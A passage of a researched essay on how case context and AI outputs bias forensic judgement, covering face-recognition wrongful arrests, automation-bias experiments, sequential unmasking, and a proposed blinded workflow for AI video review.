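*What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes the *criminalist's paradox*: an analyst who uses the rest of the case may be right more often and still make the court more likely to go wrong. Suppose a fingerprint examiner who knows nothing about the case wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons of prints from different people. If hearing about confessions raises that to once in 1,000, a reported match loses about 90 percent of its weight, other things being equal. Kukucka, a critic of Curley's review quoted by Sikorski and Gebharter, adds that an untrained person could compare fingerprints fairly accurately by copying the DNA result, though this wouldn't make that person a fingerprint expert.

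People who favor giving analysts case context often compare them with doctors, who consider the whole patient. Thompson replies that considering the whole patient is the job of the doctor who makes the diagnosis, not of the specialist who reads the scan. In one study, specialists who read heart ultrasounds reported many more false positives when they also had the patient's clinical information. In the stabbing case, the detective corresponds to the diagnosing doctor and the video tool to the specialist.

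Josiah Sutton's case shows what can happen without that separation. A Texas jury convicted him of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that she couldn't exclude him. Later testing excluded him. The analyst had known about the victim's identification before she ran her test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, so their mistakes supported each other while appearing to be independent evidence.

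Under some conditions, using context might improve verdicts overall. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes Thompson's simulated legal system, which counts a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. When 90 percent of suspects are guilty, the system does best if examiners accept weak matches. But moving from the strictest standard to the loosest raises the share of innocent suspects convicted from 0.6 to 8.1 percent. Examiners would also need to judge which suspects were probably guilty, mostly from what the police chose to tell them.

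The division of labour is harder to apply to a vision-language model, because it answers in words. If a user asked it for a likelihood ratio, it would generate the number the same way it generates the rest of its text. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) describes an approach in which each decision maker uses data on how well the method performs to assign a likelihood ratio to an expert's report. Under this approach, the detective would need to know how often her tool answers "a knife" when there is one and when there isn't. If the tool was tested without case files, she would learn little from the results about how it answers once she has uploaded hers.

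### The test of task relevance

Analysts can also know too little. Thompson cites cases in which laboratories ran useless or even harmful tests because they had misunderstood the facts. The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) proposes a test for what an analyst should receive. Let E be the features of the item, P the proposition under examination ("the suspect left this print") and NP its rival ("somebody else did"). A piece of information is task-relevant if it can help the analyst judge either of these:

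p(E | P), the probability of seeing these features if P is true

p(E | NP), the probability of seeing them if NP is true

An analysis should take into account information that affects how probable the evidence would be if the suspect were its source, or if someone else were. The likelihood ratio compares these two probabilities. If the suspect left a fingerprint, it should resemble his finger whether or not he confessed, so the confession is irrelevant to the analysis. The curve of the bottle that the print came from is relevant because a curve distorts ridges. For video, the camera's lens, frame rate and compression are relevant, but an informant's tip and the suspect's record are not.

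Information that fails the test can still matter to the case. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) gives the example of suspected poisonings in a hospital. Which nurse had access to the patients matters a great deal to the investigator, but it doesn't help a toxicologist analyse a specimen. The Commission also accepts that information can be relevant at some stages of the work and not at others. Witness statements can help someone decide which items to collect and test, and they can matter again when someone weighs the results. Some laboratories therefore appoint a *case manager*, who knows the whole case and decides what the examiner may see, and when.

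Analysts disagree about which case information to consider. In a survey that Curley and colleagues cite, between 20 and 30 percent of forensic analysts, depending on the group, said they would review a suspect's confession, and 6 to 10 percent would review his criminal history.

The test also doesn't prevent every kind of double counting, as Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) point out in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*. If a DNA sample was contaminated, the contamination is task-relevant, so the analyst allows for it and reports a weaker result. If the jury then hears about the contamination and discounts the result again, it has counted the problem twice. The same could happen with a blurred clip. Gebharter and Sikorski suggest that experts facing such a jury should use only information the jury won't have. That would be an odd rule for video, since the analyst would have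 to ignore blur that everyone in the courtroom could see. Stating in the report that the result already allows for the blur seems more practical. Gebharter and Sikorski propose a looser rule for juries that can follow how the pieces of evidence are connected, and they think a crash course in causal reasoning would be enough preparation.

### Height, time and the alleged knife

An analyst estimating the height of a man in a video clip needs the suspect's height only after she has taken her measurement. To measure the man, she marks the top of his head and the soles of his shoes and compares the distance with something of known size, such as a door frame. The suspect's height is irrelevant at this stage because it can't tell her where the man's head ends under his hood. She needs it afterwards to judge how probable her measurement would be if the man were the suspect. The Commission treats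 a suspect's DNA profile in the same way.

An analyst who knows the suspect's height before measuring the man in a video could unintentionally turn evidence in the suspect's favour into evidence against him. Suppose the suspect is 180 centimetres tall, measurements from the camera have a standard error of 4 centimetres, and men in the area average 176 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7. A measurement of 172 centimetres is about three times as probable if the man in the video is somebody else. But suppose the analyst, influenced by the suspect's height, marks the top of the man's hood instead of his head and gets 178 centimetres. That measurement is nearly twice as probable if the man is the suspect.

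Only some of the times in a case file help with analysing a clip. The hour of the recording affects the light, so it helps an analyst judge whether a bright line is a blade or a reflection. The gap between the clip and the suspect's photograph matters too, since his hair or weight may have changed. Whoever chooses the clips needs to know when the stabbing happened, but the model that describes them does not. If the model has been given 23:42 as the time of the attack and the clip carries the same time, the match could lead it to report a knife that it would not have reported from the picture alone.

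The alleged identity of an object is harder to withhold, because the analyst can't calculate p(E | P) without knowing P. She also needs to know the rival proposition, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the clip shows something dark and narrow in the man's hand, and that such a picture would appear 60 percent of the time if he held a knife, 50 percent if he held a phone, and 2 percent if his hand were empty. The likelihood ratio for a knife is then 30 against an empty hand but only 1.2 against a phone. If a detective asks only whether the man is holding a knife or nothing, the picture will strongly support the knife, even though it hardly distinguishes a knife from a phone.

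The analyst needs a list of candidate objects that includes innocent ones and doesn't reveal which one the detective suspects. When the analyst is an AI model, even a balanced list puts a word like "knife" into the prompt, which is a greater risk with the small open models in Zhang and colleagues' tests than with the strongest ones. Asking for an open description before supplying the list ensures that the list can't influence that description.

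## How an AI result changes the investigator's judgement

A detective who asks a model "When does he draw the knife?" and gets back a time, a clip and a sentence about a knife has to decide how much to believe the answer. The knife came from her question, but the answer looks like a second opinion because she didn't write it and the software has no stake in the case. If she then searches for the place where he threw the knife away and asks a witness about it, the case file will soon mention a knife in three places, all based on her own guess.

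Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how badly a detective could misjudge an AI's answer to a leading question. When GPT-6.1 Terra answered "yes" to a direct question, the likelihood ratio was about 49. When it accepted an event that the question took for granted, the ratio was at most about 2.1. Suppose the detective starts from even odds that a man had a knife, asks a question that assumes he did, and the model accepts the assumption. Her estimate should rise to at most about 68 percent (2.1/3.1). If she treats the answer as a "yes" to a direct question, it will rise to 98 percent (49/50).

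The investigator can make that mistake even if she knows exactly how accurate the tool usually is. Automation bias would also lead her to overrate the tool's answer to a neutral question. The clearest forensic experiments on automation bias use faces and fingerprints. Researchers can invent the software's result and attach it to a candidate at random, so the evidence itself can't explain any effect on people's judgement.

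### Invented scores and biographies

In face recognition, the *probe* is the picture of the unknown person, and the *candidates* are the similar faces that the software returns. Many systems also show a similarity score for each candidate and details such as earlier arrests. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka tested how both kinds of information affect people.

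The researchers recruited 156 American adults online and dropped seven who guessed the purpose of the experiment. The other 149 each completed two simulated searches, except for one person who completed only one. Each probe was a surveillance image from a real criminal investigation. The three candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online, so anyone a participant picked was presumably innocent. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the probe from 1 to 7, then named the perpetrator or answered "none of them".

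In one search, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, each came with a biographical detail. One man had convictions for similar crimes and was recently out on parole, one had been in prison when the crime happened, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Each face got its score or detail at random.

| Information shown with the face | Average similarity rating | Participants who picked him |
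|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 22 |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 19 |

Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the scores would change both the ratings and the choices. The scores changed the ratings by a full point between the highest and the lowest, but participants picked the three men about equally often. The biographies changed the ratings only slightly, yet participants picked the man with the criminal record about twice as often as either of the others.

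The result for scores is weaker than it looks. With 110 choices, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from a third to about 40 percent in the share who picked the top-scoring man. All three scores were also high, so participants may have thought everyone on the list was a strong match. The score of 98 always came first, so its effect on the ratings may be partly due to position.

The comparison between scores and biographies has a bigger flaw, because all the faces in the score search were white and all those in the biography search were Black, while 69 percent of the participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and harder comparisons are more open to bias. Stewart and Kukucka therefore can't tell whether the biographies had more effect because stories influence people more than numbers do or because the faces were harder to compare. If the stories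 were the cause, the same bias could be a problem in video review, since a vision-language model returns sentences.

Twenty-two people accused the man in prison, even though he had a perfect alibi. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but missed the dates. Many were certainly inattentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had read. Inattention usually makes an effect look smaller, so it doesn't explain the result for the man with the record.

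The participants were amateurs, as are many of the people who run face-recognition searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report which found that untrained staff at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches, and that 5 percent of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed the training.

### The order of the list

In 2012, Dror and three colleagues published an experiment on 23 trained fingerprint examiners. They inserted 3,680 search results, each a list of 15 candidate prints, into the examiners' normal casework. Some lists contained the matching print, and the researchers controlled whether it came first, last or close to one end of the list.

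The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Their false matches were more often with prints near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. Examiners also spent more time on whichever print came first, according to Stewart and Kukucka's summary. The scores of the matching prints made no difference to the examiners, so scores did not change whom or what people picked in either experiment.

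Relying on the software's ranking of candidate prints is reasonable in ordinary casework, because when a search finds the right print, it is usually at the top. But the examiner's opinion then partly repeats the ranking. *First impressions matter* (2025), a paper on fingerprint reporting, notes that no vendor has ever marketed these systems as able to determine who left a partial print at a crime scene. The systems find candidates, and the examiner is supposed to make the identification.

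A detective searching video for a man with a knife will probably watch the first few clips carefully and skim the rest. If the software ranked the clips by how well they fit her description, she will give most of her attention to the clips that best match her theory.

### What a "match" label does

Many systems give a verdict as well as a list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from a human. The researchers invented the labels and gave each pair one label for half the volunteers and the other for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched. They analysed the answers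 to 12 difficult pairs from the 343 volunteers who had passed a simple check with celebrity faces.

| Label | Judged "same" when it was the same person | Judged "same" when it was two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Eighteen percent of the volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face, while 8 percent distrusted a computer's. But the labels swayed the volunteers equally whether they were described as coming from a person or a computer.

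Two other researchers, Fysh and Bindemann, had found a similar effect and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this idea with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before saying "same". Let H be the share of same-person pairs judged "same", F the share of different-person pairs judged "same", and z a function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

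d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well people tell the pairs apart, and c measures how much resemblance they require. d′ was 1.39 with no label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people". These differences could be chance, and d′ should have fallen clearly if the labels had distracted people. The threshold c was 0.05 with "same person" and 0.27 with "different people", too large a difference to be chance. The volunteers apparently saw the faces about as well as they did without a label, but required less resemblance when the label said "same". Irrelevant information had the same effect on the examiners in Thompson's model.

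On these figures, a layperson's agreement also adds little. Without a label, a volunteer was about 3.7 times as likely to judge a pair "same" when it was the same person as when it wasn't (0.70/0.19). After a "same person" label, the ratio fell to about 2.9 (0.72/0.25). Suppose the software returns 21 candidates who are all equally likely to be the man in the footage, so the odds for each are 1 to 20. If an officer looks at one candidate without knowing the software's verdict and thinks it is him, the probability rises from about 5 percent to about 16 percent. If she has seen a "match" label first, it rises to about 13 percent, so in both cases the candidate is probably the wrong man.

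### Three arrests

A wrong answer in a laboratory study harms nobody. The three cases below come from lawsuits and news investigations, and prosecutors dropped the charges in all three.

The arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, for frauds in North Dakota served as the first example of automation bias. A woman using a fake ID had stolen from banks around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the ID through face-recognition software, which returned Lipps's social-media photo as a potential lead, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the ID, who may not have been the woman using it.

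Lipps alleges in her complaint that the Fargo detective who requested the warrant never investigated the lead thoroughly, and that the woman in the bank's surveillance footage had a different build, facial features and tattoos. Bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time, but it was she and her lawyer who produced them. Police arrested her in July 2025, and she was released on Christmas Eve. She spent part of that time in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Fargo's police chief at the time later admitted that the investigation contained errors.

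Two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis in December 2020, and the guard's brain injury left him with almost no memory of the attack. Months later, a detective uploaded a still from a blurry video to facial recognition software. The still showed a man in a hood with a surgical mask over part of his face. The software's manual called for a high-quality image, but the search still returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Under the city's policy, such results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

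Officers then showed the guard six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. An officer asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and clothing. When the guard mentioned a hat, the officer encouraged him to picture the two men in stocking caps. The guard chose Gatlin, and the officer replied, "Okay!" That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint against Gatlin. Nobody asked Gatlin where he had been until eight months after the attack, when he could no longer say for certain. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

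The officers' influence on the guard was recorded only because one of them had a body camera running. At a hearing in February 2024, a judge watched the recording and excluded the identification. Gatlin's lawyer asked the lead detective at that hearing whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and the detective said he did not. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month.

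A face-recognition match helped to outweigh the alibi of Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Somebody had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A Jacksonville sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance photos through face-recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then picked him out of a photo lineup. Police arrested him in August 2024, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a press release from the ACLU, which represents him.

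Police already had reasons to doubt the match. One McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence-plate cameras did not find his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. The ACLU says police mentioned none of this in their warrant application. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the officer who led the investigation also swore the affidavit, so the person who had formed the theory also presented the evidence to the judge.

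News4Jax's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) reports that police described the result as a 93 percent match. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, but this one is easily misread as a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man. If one stranger in 100,000 would score that high against a grainy photo, a search of ten million photographs would find about a hundred such strangers, and the score couldn't distinguish Dillon from the other ninety-nine.

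### Why the lineup didn't help

A witness who picks the same man as the software adds very little evidence when the software found him by resemblance. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may have selected someone so similar that many people couldn't tell the difference: "Of course they're going to pick him." The police in Gatlin's and Dillon's cases could still say that they had corroborated the software's result, because a witness had picked the same man.

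A witness's identification is weaker evidence if software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a witness would pick a guilty suspect out of six photographs 60 percent of the time. An innocent suspect found through a false tip looks no more like the culprit than the other five men do, so the witness might pick him 10 percent of the time. A guilty suspect is then six times as likely to be picked as an innocent one. If software found the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50 percent of the time. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the lineup gives the police almost no evidence of guilt.

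A result can also gain false support when it passes from one officer to another. A Louisiana detective used face recognition to identify Randal Quran Reid as the thief in a surveillance video, but the affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to get a second warrant for a similar theft, so both warrants relied on one search. Phone records later showed that Reid had been in Georgia.

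### How many cases there are

As of 10 June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 people in ten US states whom police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested because of face recognition. Dillon's lawyers put the number at more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4Jax, which does not explain the difference. In January 2025, the Post found at least eight.

All of these are minimum figures. The ACLU's ten states don't include Kentucky, where police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. He later showed he hadn't been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The Post found that police rarely tell the public when they have used face recognition software, and that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. Someone who pleads guilty without knowing about the search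 won't appear in any count.

The counts can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many searches or correct arrests there were. The Post's review of 23 departments with detailed records is a better guide to how police treat the results. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking the suspects to the crime, usually against their own policies. One report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

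### "A human makes the final decision"

In all of these cases, people chose the image, picked a candidate from the list, ran the lineup and applied for the warrant. Vendors and police forces often answer these worries by pointing out that a person decides. The Florence police had a policy that treated face recognition only as a source of leads, according to Osorio's complaint. The Post found that Florence officers had nevertheless arrested people in four cases without independently corroborating the match. The local prosecutor told the paper that officers must be free to use common sense.

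The experiments give some support for a human check. Howard's volunteers rejected 75 percent of the wrong pairs labelled "same person", only slightly fewer than the 81 percent they rejected without that label. A check that stops three in four false matches is worth having.

A list is much harder to check than a single pair, because every wrong candidate is another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer accepts one lookalike in four, and her judgements are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one of three is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent. Stewart and Kukucka's participants accused one of three innocent men 57 percent of the time in the biography search and 74 percent of the time in the score search. Real systems may return dozens or hundreds of candidates, including many who look more like the suspect than any lookalike the experimenters could find.

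Training only partly reduces the risk. In the studies that Stewart and Kukucka cite, professional facial examiners made errors on about 30 percent of simulated searches, even though the images were clearer than most surveillance footage. They tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives some protection. But a trained examiner for the state of Michigan chose Robert Williams from hundreds of photographs of possible suspects in a watch theft, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him. In a deposition, she described how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's, just as the examiners who wrongly matched Mayfield's fingerprint had described resemblances to the wrong man.

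Looking at the face again is a weak check for another reason. Howard and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may make mistakes because of the same facial features. If so, a face that fools the software will often fool the reviewer too. Other kinds of evidence don't share this weakness. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but he was cashing a genuine cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the transaction's timestamp would have revealed the mistake, but looking at his face again would not.

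Face recognition software has also helped to catch guilty people. Investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol used it along with phone-location data and social-media posts, in a probe that led to more than 1,200 convictions. They used matches to decide whom to investigate, and the other evidence could have shown a match to be wrong.

AI advice can also improve people's judgement of faces, provided the AI is good at the task. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the real output of a system that got every pair right. Only 10 percent of the pairs showed two different people, which is closer to real identity checks than the usual 50 percent. The advice helped participants with these mismatches. Participants who saw only a verdict were as accurate as those who saw a similarity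 score, but the verdict made people more inclined to say "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs.

None of the participants did as well as the system alone. Letting people make the final decision made the results worse because they sometimes overruled the system when it was right. This doesn't mean that police should let the software decide. Face recognition performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that nobody had independently tested it as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Without such a test, an officer can't know whether to defer to the system in a given case.

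The most promising arrangement is to have the person judge before seeing the software's result. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which examiners and algorithms compared faces separately, and combining their answers improved accuracy. They suggest that a third party combine the answers. If both conclude that the faces belong to the same person, the second answer is new evidence, apart from any mistakes they share. Most of that benefit is lost when an officer sees the software's result before looking at the face and then agrees with it.

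## Hiding the theory until the footage has been analysed

If a person and software are to judge the same evidence separately, as Howard and colleagues suggest for faces, somebody has to decide who learns what, and when. Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem for almost twenty years, starting with DNA, and most of what they worked out can be adapted to video.

### Sequential unmasking for DNA

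A faint peak on a DNA chart may be a real variant or noise. Suppose a crime-scene sample shows clear peaks for variants 12 and 14 at one location, and a faint one for variant 16. An analyst who knows that the suspect has variants 14 and 16 may be inclined to count the faint peak as real without noticing that this knowledge is influencing her.

After a meeting in Washington in December 2007, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that analysts work in a fixed order:

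1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone. She decides which variants are present, how many people contributed, and how likely it is that the test missed something. She writes down which variants would include or exclude a person.
2. She receives the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and works out what is left over for an unknown person.
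3. The laboratory calculates how common the profiles that would fit are in the population.
4. She compares the suspects' profiles with what she wrote down.

If the analyst noted in step 1 that the peak at 16 was probably noise, she can still change her mind after seeing the suspect's profile, but the file will show that she did. The calculation comes before the comparison because an analyst who does it afterwards can find excuses to leave out the locations where the suspect fits badly, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

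The simplest way to hide the theory from the analyst is to have a case manager decide what to test and how, and tell her only what she needs to interpret the chart. Case managers can accidentally reveal details in conversation, so Krane and colleagues thought laboratories might eventually need an "information firewall" between the two jobs. They also pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect whenever they search a DNA database for an unknown person.

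The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with the aim but objected that nobody knew how often this bias occurred, so nobody could tell whether the procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues replied that expectations affect human judgement in almost every area psychologists have studied, and that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, reviewed the studies they had cited. Several had tested students, and even the 14 "examiners" in Larry Miller's hair experiment were college students with 120 hours of training. A 1989 study of 180 mental health experts had found no statistically significant bias. In Dror's fingerprint experiments, most of the changed answers went from a match to an exclusion, a change that would not send an innocent person to prison.

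Ostrum's objection had some merit, but later experiments on professionals, such as Murrie's with hired experts, make it hard to argue that only students are biased. Wells's concern about whether the procedure helps has held up better.

### Limits on changing one's mind

Sequential unmasking lets the analyst revise her first reading as often as she likes, provided she records each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, pointed out that recording a biased change doesn't prevent it. But banning changes would be too strict, because the suspect's fingerprint may alert an examiner to a real feature she had overlooked. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, allows changes within limits.

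They suggested several ways to set the limits. A laboratory could cap changes at a proportion of the original analysis, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also have the examiner state her confidence in each feature before she sees the suspect's print, for instance by marking certain features green and questionable ones red. She could then revise red features fairly freely, but the laboratory would either forbid changes to green ones or have an examiner who hadn't seen the suspect's print review them. A mark with many red features is a warning, and several examiners could analyse it separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the print.

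An FBI study supports the concern. It found that in one erroneous identification, the examiner substantially revised the analysis of the crime-scene mark after seeing the comparison print.

### Ranking the information

Both procedures are designed for experts who compare two items, but detectives watching a recording and pathologists often have nothing to compare. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to expert judgements of any kind, calling it *linear sequential unmasking–expanded*. The expert starts with the raw evidence alone, then receives other information in an order based on its biasing power (how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and its relevance (how much the task requires it). In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror applies this to investigators, arguing that a detective or prosecutor should look at the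 camera recordings before reading what the eyewitnesses said.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the idea into a worksheet. The user lists each piece of information, notes where it came from, and scores it from 1 to 5 on the three properties. The worksheet scores subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so a low number is always good. There is room to explain each score and to write down what the laboratory will do about it. These are some of the scores they suggest:

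| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The ranking from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A colleague's opinion of the same item | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The case manager should judge how biasing a piece of information is separately from whether the examiner needs it. The suspect's sample can bias an examiner almost as much as a confession, but she needs it to make a comparison, so she gets it late. She doesn't need the confession, so the case manager keeps it from her.

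Quigley-McBride and colleagues filled in an example worksheet for the Mayfield case. One person would run the database search, shuffle the candidates and pass them to the examiner without their scores. The examiner would see the original ranking only after recording her opinion, and would have to justify any change she then made.

The scores are informed suggestions, not measurements, and they depend on the discipline. The type of crime gets a 4 for irrelevance, but a bloodstain pattern analyst needs to know it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues let each laboratory choose the score above which examiners never see the information.

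### Laboratories that do this

According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards working from the evidence to the suspect partly because of the Inspector General's findings in the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of laboratories use some form of sequential unmasking, but that few have published first-hand accounts of how they do it. The accounts they list include one from 2016 by Erwin Mattijssen and colleagues at the Netherlands Forensic Institute on managing case information in firearms examination.

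There seem to be no published figures on how much the Dutch arrangement changed examiners' conclusions or reduced their errors. Mattijssen and colleagues studied one part of it, the review of an examiner's work by a colleague, in real casework on bullets and cartridge cases. Quigley-McBride and colleagues count that study among those showing that reviewers who know the first examiner's opinion tend to agree with it. This is good evidence for hiding the opinion from the reviewer, but the study did not test the rest of the procedure.

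### A version for AI review

To adapt the DNA procedure to video, treat the recording as the crime-scene sample and the detective's theory as the suspect's profile. A workable version might look like this:

1. A case manager collects footage from a wider area and a longer period than the theory calls for, and lists what she asked for. She removes file names and captions that describe the incident. The model gets only task-relevant information, such as an error in a camera's clock.
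2. The model describes all the footage without any question in the prompt. The software stores the descriptions and locks them, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
3. Somebody who doesn't know the theory writes neutral questions. The model answers each one in a new session, and the software stores the answers.
4. The case manager discloses those parts of the theory that someone could check against the footage, along with any rival account. The model answers the resulting questions, again in new sessions. Confessions and criminal records stay out altogether.
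5. The software prints every changed answer beside the earlier one, with the question that produced it. Before anyone relies on the new answer, a person who has seen neither watches the clip.

Face searches need extra safeguards because everyone on the list the software returns is a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka propose hiding the scores and biographies, showing the candidates one at a time in random order, and mixing in similar-looking people who can't be the culprit, such as people who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one of these people has certainly made a mistake, and a police force can count these mistakes to learn how often its reviewers make them.

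### One robbery, step by step

Suppose a hooded man robs a petrol-station shop at about ten in the evening. The shop assistant says he had a gun. An informant names a former employee, who owns an air pistol and walks with a limp, and says he went to the shop on foot. The detective's theory is that the former employee robbed the shop with the air pistol.

The case manager obtains 45 minutes of footage from each of two cameras, one above the till and one on the forecourt. OmniEye's settings divide this into 216 overlapping windows. In the most important window, the first pass describes a man in a dark hooded jacket who takes banknotes with his left hand and keeps his right hand in his jacket pocket. Another window has a van that stops at the edge of the forecourt twelve minutes earlier and leaves just after him.

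A colleague from another unit, who knows only that something happened in the shop, writes the questions. What, if anything, is each person holding? How does each person walk? Who arrives or leaves at about the same time? The model answers that the man's right hand is not visible and that nothing stands out about his walk.

Then the case manager asks about the gun and the limp. The model now answers that the pocket shows the outline of a pistol and that the man favours his left leg.

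Both answers have changed, although the footage is the same. In the record, "right hand not visible" appears next to "outline of a pistol". Suppose a reviewer who has read neither entry watches the clip and sees a stiff fold in the pocket but can't tell what is making it. The report should then state that the man kept his right hand in his pocket, and that the model mentioned a pistol only after somebody asked about a gun.

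The limp may turn out differently. The reviewer watches everyone who crosses the forecourt, without knowing whom the police suspect, and notes how each person walks. If she also notes a limp in the hooded man's left leg, the question has drawn attention to something real that the first pass missed. Dror and colleagues didn't want to forbid this kind of change.

The detective would probably not have asked about the van. The van doesn't clear the former employee, but it fits badly with the informant's story that he walked, and it was recorded in the file before anyone had a reason to ignore it.

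### What OmniEye already does

Keita and colleagues gave OmniEye its question-free pass to make footage searchable, but it also does the work of step 2.

The software locks those descriptions with a chain of codes. For window *i*, it calculates:

hᵢ = SHA256(f, i, oᵢ, tᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short code, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different code. In the formula, f is the code of the video file, oᵢ is what the model wrote about window i, tᵢ is when the software stored it, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous window's code. If somebody later edits or deletes the description of window 40, a check finds where the break is. But a person with full control of the database could recalculate every code from that point on. The case manager could guard against this by sending the last code to someone outside the police force on the day of the analysis.

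A separate log, chained in the same way, records what people and the software do afterwards. For each question, it holds the wording, a list of the windows the model re-examined, and codes for the model's outputs and the final answer, so a leading question stays on record. The codes can prove that a saved answer is genuine, but an answer can't be recovered from its code if nobody saved it.

Officers can also correct a description. The software keeps the original, but its debrief reports use the corrected version. If an officer changes "phone" to "knife", the report is based on "knife", and a reader would have to go back to the database to find out that the description had been changed.

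### What the Rochester evaluation measured

Keita and colleagues tested whether the first pass points reviewers to the right footage. They drew 1,000 recordings from the more than 90,000 held by the Rochester police, and 993 of the 1,000 were usable. OmniEye divided these into 17,096 windows and labelled 67.4 percent of them "Boring", 29.1 percent "Could be interesting" and 3.5 percent "Must absolutely watch". It also scored how unusual each window was. Two trained annotators then judged 500 of the windows without seeing the labels or scores.

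One annotator thought 278 windows were worth reviewing, and the other thought 59 were, including 56 of the first annotator's 278. The two mostly agreed about which footage was more interesting but disagreed about how interesting it had to be to merit review. The unusualness score was a useful guide, since the first annotator had rated 60 percent of the 25 highest-scoring windows as high priority, compared with 18 percent of the whole sample.

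The labels work much less well as a filter. Somebody who skipped everything labelled "Boring" would have missed 147 of the first annotator's 278 windows, including 42 of the 90 that she had rated high priority. A blinded review can't save time by skipping those descriptions, because the labels would then determine what evidence enters the case. Keita and colleagues use the labels only to decide what to look at first.

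Their evaluation did not measure how accurate the descriptions were, or whether the wording of a question changed the answers.

### How a leading question gets back in

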